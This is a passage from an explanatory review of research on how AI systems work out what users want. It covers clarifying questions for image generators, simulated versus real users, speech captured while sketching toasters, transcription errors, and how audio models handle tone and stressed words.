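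Suppose that Sarah's icon involves three independent choices with two options each, which makes eight possible intents. In this invented example, 90% of people who type her prompt want a mountain and 10% want a boot. 70% want a flat style and 30% want a hand-drawn one, and they split evenly between a blue and a green background. Getting the main image wrong lowers satisfaction by 20 points, the style by 5 and the background by 1. Answering a question also lowers it by 1 point.

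| Question | Information gain | Expected loss avoided | Minus the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain or boot? | 0.47 bits | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Flat or hand-drawn? | 0.88 bits | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Blue or green? | 1.00 bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Ranking the questions by information gain puts them in exactly the wrong order, because the most uncertain detail matters least. Drawing immediately has an expected loss of 4 points. Asking about the main image and the style, then guessing the background, lowers the total to 2.5, including the penalty for asking. Asking all three questions raises it to 3.

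With the losses as weights, APE's score would rank the questions correctly here, but it doesn't always track the loss. A 90–10 split has almost half the entropy of an even split but only a fifth of the chance of a wrong guess, so the score overrates questions whose answers are fairly predictable. It also leaves out the burden of asking, so Sarah has to decide when APE should stop.

Dong and colleagues tested the full rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with a language model estimating the probabilities. They compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model was confident enough. It matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question.

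In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also account for the user correcting mistakes afterwards. On household planning tasks, their system satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where users could easily correct an answer, the system often estimated that asking first would gain nothing.

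The same reasoning applies to quick image generators. If Sarah loses 3 points when she has to reject a mountain and ask for a boot, drawing the mountain immediately loses her 0.3 points on average, less than the 1 point she loses for a question. A wrong guess is more serious when a software agent has already paid for the wrong flight. The calculation for images depends on Sarah noticing and rejecting a wrong picture, which is less certain if people fixate on the first version they see.

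### What APE's questions gained

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with simulated users played by GPT-4o-mini. On DesignBench, the simulated user saw the target image. On 29 professional design tasks from another collection, IDEA-Bench, it had a complete written brief. These are the IDEA-Bench scores on two measures of similarity to reference images, where higher is better:

| Method | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
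|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions chosen by a language model alone | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.621 |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Letting a language model choose the questions raised the DINOv2 score by 0.125 over the original prompt. Using APE's formula to choose them added only 0.017 more, far less than the uncertainty in either score (about ±0.14). Rewriting the prompt without asking questions helped much less than asking them.

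The gains depended on how much the prompt left open. DINOv2 similarity rose by 85% for interior design but only 7% for landmark buildings, perhaps because the generator had already learned what those buildings looked like. On DesignBench, all four methods scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Hahn and colleagues had found much larger gains on the same images, using a different generator and more open-ended questions.

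The IDEA-Bench result is also somewhat circular. FLUX.1 drew the reference images from the briefs, and a version of FLUX.1 also drew the test pictures. The simulated user answered from the same briefs, so the test partly measures how well APE can reconstruct the brief behind each reference image.

Wen and colleagues recruited 128 participants through the crowdworking site Prolific and gave each of them one of eight kinds of design task, such as a poster, a logo or a dream interior. Participants came up with their own idea and had up to 15 minutes to produce it. Half used APE, and the other half wrote and revised prompts themselves.

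Afterwards, participants rated how well the system had helped them realize their idea on four seven-point scales, three based on the gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues described and one overall. The total was 21.84 for APE and 18.23 for ordinary prompting, an increase of 19.8%, or an average of about 0.9 points per scale. Reported workload did not differ significantly.

APE users also needed fewer attempts to get a picture they were happy with, 4.88 on average compared with 8.06. But that count leaves out the several pictures that came with each question. The 64 APE users answered 676 questions, more than ten each, so they must have looked at more pictures in total. They rated only 53% of the questions as useful.

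People in the study preferred APE to writing prompts unaided, but this doesn't show that the formula was responsible, because no participant tried a version in which a language model simply asked whatever seemed sensible. That version achieved most of the gain on IDEA-Bench.

### The effect of being asked

APE users might have felt better understood partly because the system asked them questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 180 people and a chatbot that recommended things like earbuds, apartments and smart locks. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, one proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

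People who had answered questions felt the assistant was better aligned with what they wanted. They also spent less time checking its recommendations (55 seconds on average, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Some of this extra approval was deserved, because the recommendations took their preferences into account. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they named the planted error.

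More worryingly, people who answered questions accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the error was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. A question about who should install the lock seems to have made people less likely to check the installation date.

Zheng and colleagues based their alignment ratings on the same three gaps as Wen and colleagues. Some of APE's 19.8% may therefore reflect the experience of being asked rather than better pictures. Independent raters could not have settled this by looking at the results, because only the participants knew what they had in mind.

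### Training a model to ask better questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give users a photograph to reproduce rather than relying on users' impressions. They also train the model to choose questions instead of giving it a scoring formula.

The training starts from long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model splits each description into at least 20 details, hides between one and fifteen of them, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail, and a simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a new description, and a model judge checks it for the hidden details.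 The reward is

reward = (hidden details recovered) / (hidden details)

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each round of training, it had 32 separate conversations about the same request, and the training made its choices in the better-than-average conversations more likely. It learned from experience which kinds of question tended to lead to better results, without ever having to state how uncertain or important a detail was.

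On 78 new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training made the model better at asking questions but not at guessing what a typical photograph contains.

The training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions, because the number of questions was fixed and the reward did not penalize asking them. When the researchers let trained models decide when to stop, the models asked too few questions, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient simulated users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than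 the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient ones.

When the number of questions is fixed, the model also has an incentive to ask for more in each one. After training, its questions were over 20 words longer, and 31% of the answers it received contained two or more hidden details. The only comparison was with the same model before training, so it is unclear how well a much larger model would do with good instructions alone.

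The researchers then tested the trained model with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for it, and could answer up to 15 questions or stop at any point. These are the averages:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time per round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
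| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, although they had more to read and write. But the model's advantage across all the comparisons of texts and images was smaller with people (0.014–0.034) than with simulated users (0.040–0.195). People's opening requests had a median length of 74 words, which may have left less to ask about.

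### Simulated users and real ones

All these systems, and the model that learned to ask about photographs, relied on simulated users with complete, fixed intents for training or testing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much testing with such users can overstate a system's performance. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

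The customer service agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all the relevant details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The gap arose even though the people, like the simulators, had a fixed goal and did not change their minds. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found that 24 simulators behaved very differently from real users on coding and writing tasks.

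Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user can fail to improve it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no clear difference in math or coding.

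Pranav M R and colleagues also used a language model to play the user, yet their training did help real people. This is probably because the people, like the simulator, had a fixed target they could consult at any time. The result is good evidence that such training helps someone describe a picture in front of them, but weaker evidence that it helps someone who is still imagining one.

Several of APE's users formed preferences while they answered. One had never thought about lighting but said that "seeing the options, I definitely had a preference". Another began with a 21-word request for a large bedroom with a fireplace and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the bed. Wen and colleagues describe this as discovering preferences, though they acknowledge their method assumes the preferences already exist. Without a record of what the person wanted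 at the start, it is hard to tell whether the questions uncovered a taste for pastel murals or created one. Giving different people different options for the same request would help distinguish these possibilities.

A question is also less useful if the answer is only a passing whim. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalized AI agents, proves a rule for decisions with two options. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake without asking exceeds the burden of the question plus the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose one in ten answers to the question about Sarah's icon doesn't reflect what the person wants. Mountains are nine times as popular as boots, so an answer of "boot" would leave the two equally likely. The question would then be useless, even if answering it were no burden.

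People seem to tolerate more questions when answering takes less effort. In the photograph study, participants had to type their answers and answered a median of three questions out of a possible 15. APE's users answered more than ten, mostly with a click, and saw finished pictures in between, though some still wished they could skip a question or go back. Both groups were paid, and the people matching photographs were also offered a bonus for good results. Someone who wants a quick picture may answer one question at most, and in the photograph study, the trained model had no significant advantage over the untrained one until people had answered more than one.

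## Speaking while sketching

Answering an image generator's questions takes up the user's time. Designers often give the same kind of information without being asked, because many of them talk while they draw. A designer can quickly sketch where a toaster's slots go while explaining that the box beside them holds jam.

Most sketch-to-image tools accept only a drawing, a typed prompt or both, so designers have to stop drawing to describe what they mean. *TalkSketch* (Shi, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with six designers, who found that stopping to write long prompts disrupted their sketching. The researchers, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built a drawing tool that also records speech. Their group has since run two experiments on what the speech adds.

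### Fifty-eight toasters

Shi, Herremans and Choo (2026), in *When Drawing Is Not Enough*, used the tool to collect TalkSketchD, a set of sketches paired with what the designers said while making them. Eleven participants each spent 30 minutes inventing as many toasters as they could, drawing on an iPad and saying their ideas aloud as they came. Google's speech recognizer transcribed their speech live, and the researchers left its mistakes uncorrected because a real product would have to handle them too. After the session, participants described what they had intended. The dataset contains 58 sketches, each with a transcript and a description that served as the reference intent.

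Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google image generator, then drew every toaster twice. The first time, it received the sketch and the prompt "Render this as a real toaster based on the sketch." The second time, it also received the transcript, and the prompt ended "based on the sketch and user prompt."

The judge was another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It read the participant's description, looked at both pictures, scored each from 1 to 7 and picked a winner. Form covered shape, color, material and style, function covered the features described, and experience covered how the toaster would be to use. These are the median scores, with the range of the middle half in parentheses:

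| | Sketch alone | Sketch and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 2 (1.25–4) | 7 (6–7) |
| Function | 2 (1–4) | 7 (6–7) |
| Experience | 2 (1–3) | 7 (7–7) |
| Overall | 2 (1–3) | 7 (7–7) |

If someone picked one picture at random from each set, the one made with a transcript would have the higher overall score about 92% of the time, counting a tie as half.

One participant sketched a playful, monster-like toaster with three status lights. From the sketch alone, the generator drew a conventional toaster with three windows on the front. When it also had the transcript of the participant's speech, it drew a monster with three lights. But the speech recognizer had written "tree" instead of "three", so the picture also had tree-like scenery around the toaster.

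Another participant wanted a toaster that applied spreads and toppings automatically. The picture generated from the sketch alone showed the toppings in jars outside the machine, while the one generated with the transcript showed them in built-in compartments, which was closer to the intent. Shi and colleagues note that this participant had said little that the sketch didn't already show, so the improvement may have been luck. The generator made only one picture per condition, and a second attempt from the sketch alone might also have put the toppings inside.

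### How much the scores can show

The gap is large enough that the transcripts almost certainly helped, at least by the judge's assessment. But the experiment can't show whether speech was responsible, because nobody typed a description of the same toasters. The generator received text in both cases, and the longer text held details about the design. A typed paragraph with those details might have done as well or better. The generator also never received the recordings, so the experiment didn't test whether tone of voice helps.

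TalkSketchD also lacks a condition with only the transcript. If that condition had also scored 7, the drawings would have contributed little that the judge could detect.

The way the researchers recorded the intent favors words. The people who wrote the descriptions had just spent half an hour talking about the designs, so they probably reused some of their own phrases. A written description also covers only what the designer could put into words. If someone cared about the exact curve of a lid, the sketch might show it but the description would probably leave it out, and the judge could give full marks to a picture with the wrong curve.

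The judge's scores also seem generous. At least three-quarters of the pictures made with transcripts got the maximum overall score, even though the transcripts were full of errors and some participants had said little. But the sketch-only pictures got a median of 2 for form, the quality that a drawing should convey best. The sketches may have been very rough, or the judge may have exaggerated the difference on every scale because it was shown both pictures together and had to name a winner. Shi and colleagues don't report swapping the order of the pictures, a common precaution because model judges can favor one position.

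The generator and the judge are both Gemini models, but a general bias toward Gemini's pictures would favor both conditions equally, since the same generator drew them all. However, the two models may both associate "playful" with a look that the designer doesn't. The designers' own ratings of the pictures could have settled this, but the study didn't collect them.

Shi and colleagues also used the wrong kind of statistical test. Each sketch produced two pictures, so the test should have compared the scores within each pair, but the Mann–Whitney U test treats the two sets as unrelated. With a gap this large, a paired test would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion. The reported p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁴, are still far too small, because the test assumes that 58 sketches by 11 people are independent, and a designer who explains one toaster well will tend to explain the others well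 too. If each designer counted only once and all 11 gained from the transcript, the p-value would be about 0.001, which is still convincing.

### Would typed words have worked as well?

*Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026) tested sketches combined with typed words, though not speech. Nine design students invented mascots with an image generator under three conditions: a typed prompt, a sketch alone, and a sketch with a few typed tags. After each task, they rated how well they could express the direction and scope of what they wanted to explore.

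The students found it harder to express themselves with a sketch alone than with a typed prompt. The researchers estimated a 95% probability that the difference was real for direction and 98% for scope. Adding tags removed most of the disadvantage. With tags, ratings no longer differed reliably from those for typed prompts, and the probability that tags improved the scope rating was 96%. A few typed words can therefore provide much of the benefit that transcripts appear to have provided in TalkSketchD.

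The study is small, and its image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was already years out of date. Adding words to sketches may also have a drawback. Students produced 68 ideas of their own after working with sketches alone, 55 after typed prompts and 54 after sketches with tags. Ideas from sketches with tags also tended to be slightly less original than those from typed prompts. A vague picture may be more useful than an accurate one to a designer who is still looking for an idea.

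Even if typed and spoken words work equally well, people may use different words when they speak. In *Chart What I Say*, Ponochevnyi and Kuzminykh (2024) gave 25 people short texts containing statistics and asked them to imagine a chart for each text and describe it aloud, as if instructing a virtual assistant. The spoken instructions averaged 175 words, whereas typed instructions from an existing collection averaged 10.

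That comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of speaking. The people who typed only had to describe a finished chart in front of them, while the people who spoke had to invent one. The researchers also asked the speakers clarifying questions, which may have led them to say more.

In *Talk Me Through It*, Ponochevnyi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 23 other people type instructions for imagined charts, using the same texts. The typed instructions averaged 80 words, which reduced the gap in length between spoken and typed instructions from a factor of 17 to about 2. In a further study, 19 people both spoke and typed instructions to a working system. Their opening requests averaged 78 words when spoken and 58 when typed. Most of the original difference therefore came from the task and the people.

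The content differed too. These are the shares of instructions for imagined charts that contained each kind of material:

| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the chart, such as titles and axes | 82% | 98% |
| Color, size or orientation | 24% | 46% |
| Position, order or number of parts | 28% | 45% |
| Repeated steps, references back or requests for advice | 38% | 31% |
| Corrections, repetition or comments on the description itself | 61% | 20% |

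Ponochevnyi and colleagues call the spoken instructions richer. They did contain more revision and commentary, but the typed ones were almost twice as likely to specify a color, size or orientation, which short prompts tend to leave open. Someone typing can reread the request and notice what is missing, while someone speaking is more likely to keep going.

Talking may help people more with finding ideas than with specifying them. Modi Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analyzed 957 debates between students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones but covered a wider range of ideas. Speaking would be useful to someone designing a new product, though it also gives the model more to sort through.

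A designer can talk while sketching but has to stop to type a description, even though the description might hold the same information. Neither comparison measures this advantage of speech.

### Errors in the transcript

The generator could have used the sketch in the "tree" example to correct the transcript. The sketch showed three lights and no trees, so a person who read "tree lights" beside it would probably have guessed that the speaker said "three lights". The generator drew the three lights but also added trees.

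Many people in Singapore pronounce "three" much like "tree", so the recognizer may have captured the sound accurately but chosen the wrong word. In another TalkSketchD transcript, "jams" became "gems", which could lead a model to draw jewels in a toaster.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured how such changes affect language models. They altered the wording of test questions in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge to imitate transcripts of speech, then gave them to five small open models. These are the average changes in accuracy, relative to the original questions:

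| Change to the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as conversational speech | −7.4% |
| Conversational speech with fillers such as "um" deleted | −7.6% |
| Rewritten as a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Fillers added to the written question | −4.4% |
| Some words swapped for others that sound alike | −0.4% |
| Speech compressed by an AI into concise text | −24.1% |

Deleting the fillers from conversational speech didn't help, so the looser sentence structure must have caused most of the harm. Swapping words that sound alike did almost no harm, but the test changed at most three words per question and never changed number words, so it didn't cover errors such as "tree" for "three".

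Compression lowered accuracy the most, partly because it changed what some questions meant. When Hu and colleagues counted only the questions that a model judged unchanged in meaning, accuracy still fell by 14.9%. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to compress the questions, and a better one would probably lower accuracy less. But some dictation apps also use an AI model to tidy what people say before they send it, and if the tidying drops a detail, it can mislead the model that receives the text, just as a bad prompt rewrite can.

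These losses don't contradict the gains in TalkSketchD. A written maths problem is already complete, so turning it into speech can only make it harder to follow, whereas even a garbled remark adds information to an incomplete sketch of a toaster. Hu and colleagues also used only simulated transcripts, so their figures don't include the mistakes a speech recognizer makes with real voices.

*Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) studied 919 students in an introductory programming course. The students had to describe small programs well enough for GPT-4o-mini to write them, and could either type or speak. On the first two of three problems, typed prompts worked at the first attempt 52% and 58% of the time, compared with 35% and 38% for voice prompts sent without editing. The difference on the third, harder problem was not significant.

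Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who edit their transcripts may do as well as those who type, because the difference between these groups was not significant. This is weak evidence that the groups do equally well, since only 26 students edited a transcript on the first problem, and their success rate of 38% was much closer to that of students who spoke and left the transcript unedited than to that of students who typed.

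The students also chose their own method, and 813 of them only typed. Those who spoke may have differed from those who typed in ability or in how carefully they worked. Many students complained that the recognizer made mistakes, that fixing them took too long or that they couldn't talk in a noisy room. Fifteen students who weren't native English speakers worried that the recognizer would misinterpret their accents.

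Giving the model the audio directly would avoid the recognizer's mistakes, but the model might then follow the instruction less well. *Do What I Say* (2026) tested two open models that accept audio, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni, on written prompts and human recordings of the same prompts. Written prompts worked better for transcription and translation, whether they were formal or casual, short or detailed. The results were mixed when the task was to produce speech.

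### Designers with a live AI

Earlier systems that combined drawing with speech mostly used the speech as deliberate commands or labels. Some newer ones pick up speech during drawing, including one that turns children's spoken stories into pictures. *CommSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether designers benefit when an AI model can use whatever they happen to say while sketching.

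Twenty-four people with design experience, mostly students, each spent 30 minutes inventing toasters on a digital canvas with a built-in chatbot. When a designer opened the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short interpretation of the current design, which the designer could correct, build on or turn into a picture. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups of 12. In one group, the model received only the sketch. In the other, it also received a transcript of anything the designer had said while drawing, though no one in either group had to talk.

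Participants then rated the experience on 13 seven-point scales. The medians differed most clearly on six of them:

| Rating | Sketch only | Sketch and speech | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Enjoyment | 5.0 | 6.5 | 0.015 | 0.091 |
| Expressiveness | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.019 | 0.097 |
| Results worth the effort | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
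| Communication | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.045 | 0.268 |
| Control over the AI | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.049 | 0.268 |

The correction is needed because anyone who tests 13 ratings has a good chance of finding a difference by luck. The researchers used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They applied it separately to the six ratings of creativity and the seven of collaboration. Alignment was the only rating still below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.004 × 7 = 0.028. Correcting all 13 together would have raised it to about 0.052, just above the threshold. The difference is probably real, but with 12 people in each group its size is uncertain.

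CommSketch is better evidence than TalkSketchD that speech is useful in practice. In CommSketch, the designers themselves judged how well the AI understood them. Those who couldn't use speech felt less well understood, even though both groups could explain their ideas by writing notes on the canvas and typing to the chatbot.

However, nobody scored the finished designs against what the designers wanted, and that feeling is not a substitute for such a score. People may also feel better understood just because a system is listening to them, much as people felt better aligned with the shopping chatbot after it questioned them.

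The designers' replies to the AI's interpretations give some independent support. Three of the designers who only sketched mostly had to correct the AI's basic reading of the design, and two more corrected it as often as they accepted it. Nobody in the speech group replied mostly with such corrections. Half of the speech group most often accepted the interpretation and asked for a picture, compared with two people in the sketch-only group.

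In many of the misreadings, the model misidentified the object. It mistook a triangular toaster for a tent, one shaped like a disk player for a game or puzzle, and one shaped like a bus for an actual bus. One designer corrected it with the single word "Toaster". The instruction that asked the model for an interpretation didn't mention toasters, although everyone was designing one. Adding that word might have prevented many of these errors without recording any speech. The missing word can't explain the result in TalkSketchD, where both prompts included "toaster".

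All 12 designers in each group conveyed what their toaster should look like, and nearly all conveyed how it should work (12 with speech and ten without). But nine people in the speech group also expressed how it should feel to use, such as being portable, safe or funny, compared with two in the other group. One described a toaster like a lunchbox, with a battery and a handle, that people could carry around. The handle would be easy to draw, but the drawing wouldn't show whether it was for taking the toaster to the park or just lifting it out of a cupboard.

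The count of nine against two probably overstates the difference. The researchers counted what people drew, wrote on the canvas or said aloud, but not what they typed to the chatbot. A designer in the sketch-only group who typed "make it easy to carry" would not have been counted.

Nine of the 12 people in the speech group said talking helped them convey things the drawing couldn't. One pointed out that a sketched lever might not look like a lever, but the AI would understand if the designer called it one. Another said that explaining the design afterward would mean reconstructing it from memory, and some details might be gone by then, a loss that doesn't depend on how well a person types.

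### Remarks that outlast the drawing

A designer's intent can change several times in half an hour. One CommSketch participant drew a freezer with a toaster on top and asked the AI how to integrate the two better. The AI suggested adding an insulated compartment and managing the heat between the two machines, and the designer asked for a prototype with those features. A reference intent recorded ten minutes earlier would have been out of date. TalkSketchD avoids this problem by collecting descriptions at the end, but these descriptions may leave out ideas the designer wanted at first and then dropped.

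The transcript keeps ideas that the designer has since abandoned. In an invented example, a designer sketching a toaster says "it needs a big handle", draws one, then erases it after deciding that the toaster should fit in a drawer. CommSketch gives the model the current sketch and the transcript so far, but doesn't link each remark to the lines it described. The model therefore receives a toaster without a handle and a request for one. Speech is useful because it supplies what the drawing lacks, so the model may put the handle back.

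How much should it trust the remark? Suppose designers later drop 20% of the features they mention, and never leave a dropped feature in the drawing. Suppose also that they don't bother to draw 30% of the features they still want. If the handle is missing from the sketch, the chance that the designer has dropped it is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%

The remark was 80% reliable when the designer made it, but the missing handle reduces that to 55%. The model can't judge much better than that whether the remark still applies from the finished sketch alone. If the input also showed the designer drawing a handle and then erasing it, the model could be much more confident that the remark was out of date.

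TalkSketchD could be used to study this because its speech is synchronized with the drawing. The image experiment didn't test whether that timing helps, since the generator received only the sketch and the words. Timing wouldn't settle every case either. Shi and colleagues note in the CommSketch paper that a designer may erase a handle only to draw a better one, or to change its shape while keeping the idea.

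Some remarks are not requests. Designers think aloud, considering options and then rejecting them, and one participant said that people don't necessarily regard these comments as instructions. In a transcript, "maybe it could have wings" appears next to "it has to fit in a drawer", and the model has to infer which one the designer meant as an instruction.

Shi and colleagues propose linking remarks to regions of the canvas and letting designers see and correct which intentions the AI still treats as active. A designer could then delete the handle from the record as well as from the drawing. But stopping to tidy a list of old remarks would interrupt the designer, which recording speech was supposed to avoid.

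## Tone of voice and stressed words

The sentence "I didn't say she stole the money" changes meaning depending on which word the speaker stresses. Stressing "I" suggests that someone else said it, stressing "she" suggests that someone else stole the money, and stressing "money" suggests that she stole something else. An ordinary transcript doesn't show which meaning the speaker intended, because the words are the same each time. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) uses this sentence to introduce a test of whether AI models can tell such meanings apart.

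When designers described toasters while sketching them, transcripts alone improved the pictures, so words can help a lot. Adding the recording helps further only if the sound contains information that the words don't and the model uses it.

### How much the sound adds

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much recordings reveal about whether a sentence is sarcastic, which emotion the speaker expresses, and whether the sentence is a question. As in the toast example, they measured this by the average drop in entropy once a channel is known.

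Nobody can list every possible recording with its probability, so they estimated the entropy by training classifiers. A classifier gives each possible answer for a clip a probability *p*. The average of −log₂ *p* for the correct answer, over clips the classifier didn't train on, is an upper estimate of the true remaining uncertainty, and a better classifier gives a closer estimate.

For the words, the researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. For the sound, they used versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. The sarcasm data consisted of 690 lines from sitcoms, half of them sarcastic. The other clips came from podcasts, with ten labels for emotion and about equal numbers of questions and other sentences. These are the results in bits:

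| | Uncertainty at the start | Removed by the words | Removed by the recording | Extra from the sound | Share still left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Emotion | about 2.4 | under 0.06 | about 0.5 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Question or not | about 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 35% |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the extra information and, for sarcasm and emotion, the fraction of uncertainty that the recording removed. The other figures can be calculated from these and their reported ratios between recordings and words.

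The recording therefore left about four fifths of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion unresolved. For sarcasm, it gave about as much information as a clue that is right 77% of the time, while the words gave as much as a clue that is right 58% of the time. The invented value of 0.32 bits for the playful voice in the toast example is fairly realistic.

The sound of a sentence added almost twice as much information, in bits, about whether it was a question as about whether it was sarcastic, and both started with about one bit of uncertainty. The researchers conclude that prosody adds comparatively little about questions, which is true relative to the words, since English word order shows that many sentences are questions. But without the question mark, only the voice shows that a sentence like "You're leaving already?" is a question.

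All these figures are for single sentences heard without context. The lines before a sarcastic remark often make the sarcasm clear, so the words would provide more information if those lines were included. A stronger text model than GPT-2 might also extract more information from the sentence itself, which would reduce how much the sound adds, while a stronger speech model would increase it. Sarcasm is also much rarer in ordinary talk than in this dataset, so there is less than one bit of uncertainty about whether an ordinary sentence is sarcastic.

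Another problem with the sitcom clips is that a classifier could use cues other than prosody. Some characters are sarcastic far more often than others, and the audience may laugh at the joke. Yadavalli and colleagues count these cues as prosody because they treat everything in a recording beyond the words as prosody. They argue that non-prosodic information, such as background noise and the speaker's identity, is mostly irrelevant.

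*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared text and speech models on a narrower task, finding the emphasized words in English audiobooks. Software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis based on its pitch, loudness and duration. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent level in the training data was right 62.0% of the time. The best text model was right 68.8% of the time, and the best speech model, a classifier that used Whisper's internal states, was right 84.7% of the time.

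Better text models probably wouldn't close this gap. Increasing Alibaba's Qwen models from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a simple classifier using their internal states only from 65.7% to 66.7%. Giving text models up to three preceding sentences changed their accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Two people reading the same text aloud agreed on only 63.8% of the levels, so no model could predict both readings from the text.

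The speech models followed the reader they heard. On texts that a second person had also read, the Whisper classifier matched the reader it heard on 80.3% of the words and the other reader on 65.8%. One of the best text models matched the same readers on 67.4% and 70.6% of the words, respectively, which suggests that it had learned roughly what different readers have in common.

Some of the speech models' advantage is built in, because the software computed the correct answers from the same recordings. "Emphasis" here means that a word is louder, longer or higher in pitch, for whatever reason. An audiobook reader who stresses the last word of a phrase is mostly following a habit of English, whereas someone who stresses "she" in the sentence about the money is hinting that someone else stole it.

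### Choosing between two meanings

StressTest covers stress that changes what a sentence means. Annotators wrote sentences with at least two possible meanings, and a professional actor recorded each one with the stress in different places. For example, in "I didn't take your book", stress on "book" implies that the speaker took something else. The model receives one recording and picks one of two written meanings, so guessing would be right about half the time.

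| System | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
| Stress detector, then GPT-4o | Recording | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o's audio version | Recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Recording | 64.6% |
| Five other open models | Recording | 49.5–56.8% |

GPT-4o usually worked out the meaning when the text marked the stressed words, so reasoning isn't the main obstacle. Its audio version, a closely related model, scored 17 points lower on the recordings. In the third row, a specialized program called WhiStress transcribed the recordings, marked the stressed words and passed the result to GPT-4o. This did better than giving the audio directly to any of the general audio models. A transcript can therefore preserve stress if the transcription software marks it.

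Yosha and colleagues also asked the models to name the stressed words. Gemini 2.5 Pro found about three quarters of them, but nearly two thirds of the words it named weren't stressed. It still did fairly well at choosing between two possible meanings, perhaps because seeing the options narrowed down which words to listen for. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

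### Where the tone gets lost

A wrong answer on StressTest could have any of three causes. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) separates them by examining the internal states of four open models. A model fails to *perceive* the tone if the part that processes sound loses it. It *misinterprets* the tone if its later internal states point to the wrong category, such as a statement when the speaker asked a question. It *underuses* the tone if those states point to the right category but the answer doesn't match it, for example because the model answered from the words alone.

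The researchers used recordings in which the tone changed but the words stayed the same or nearly the same. In one set, 72 speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" both as a statement and as a question. In two others, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors spoke in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. To find out what a model had represented, they applied its final word-choosing step to its earlier internal states and checked whether those states favored words such as "question" or "statement".

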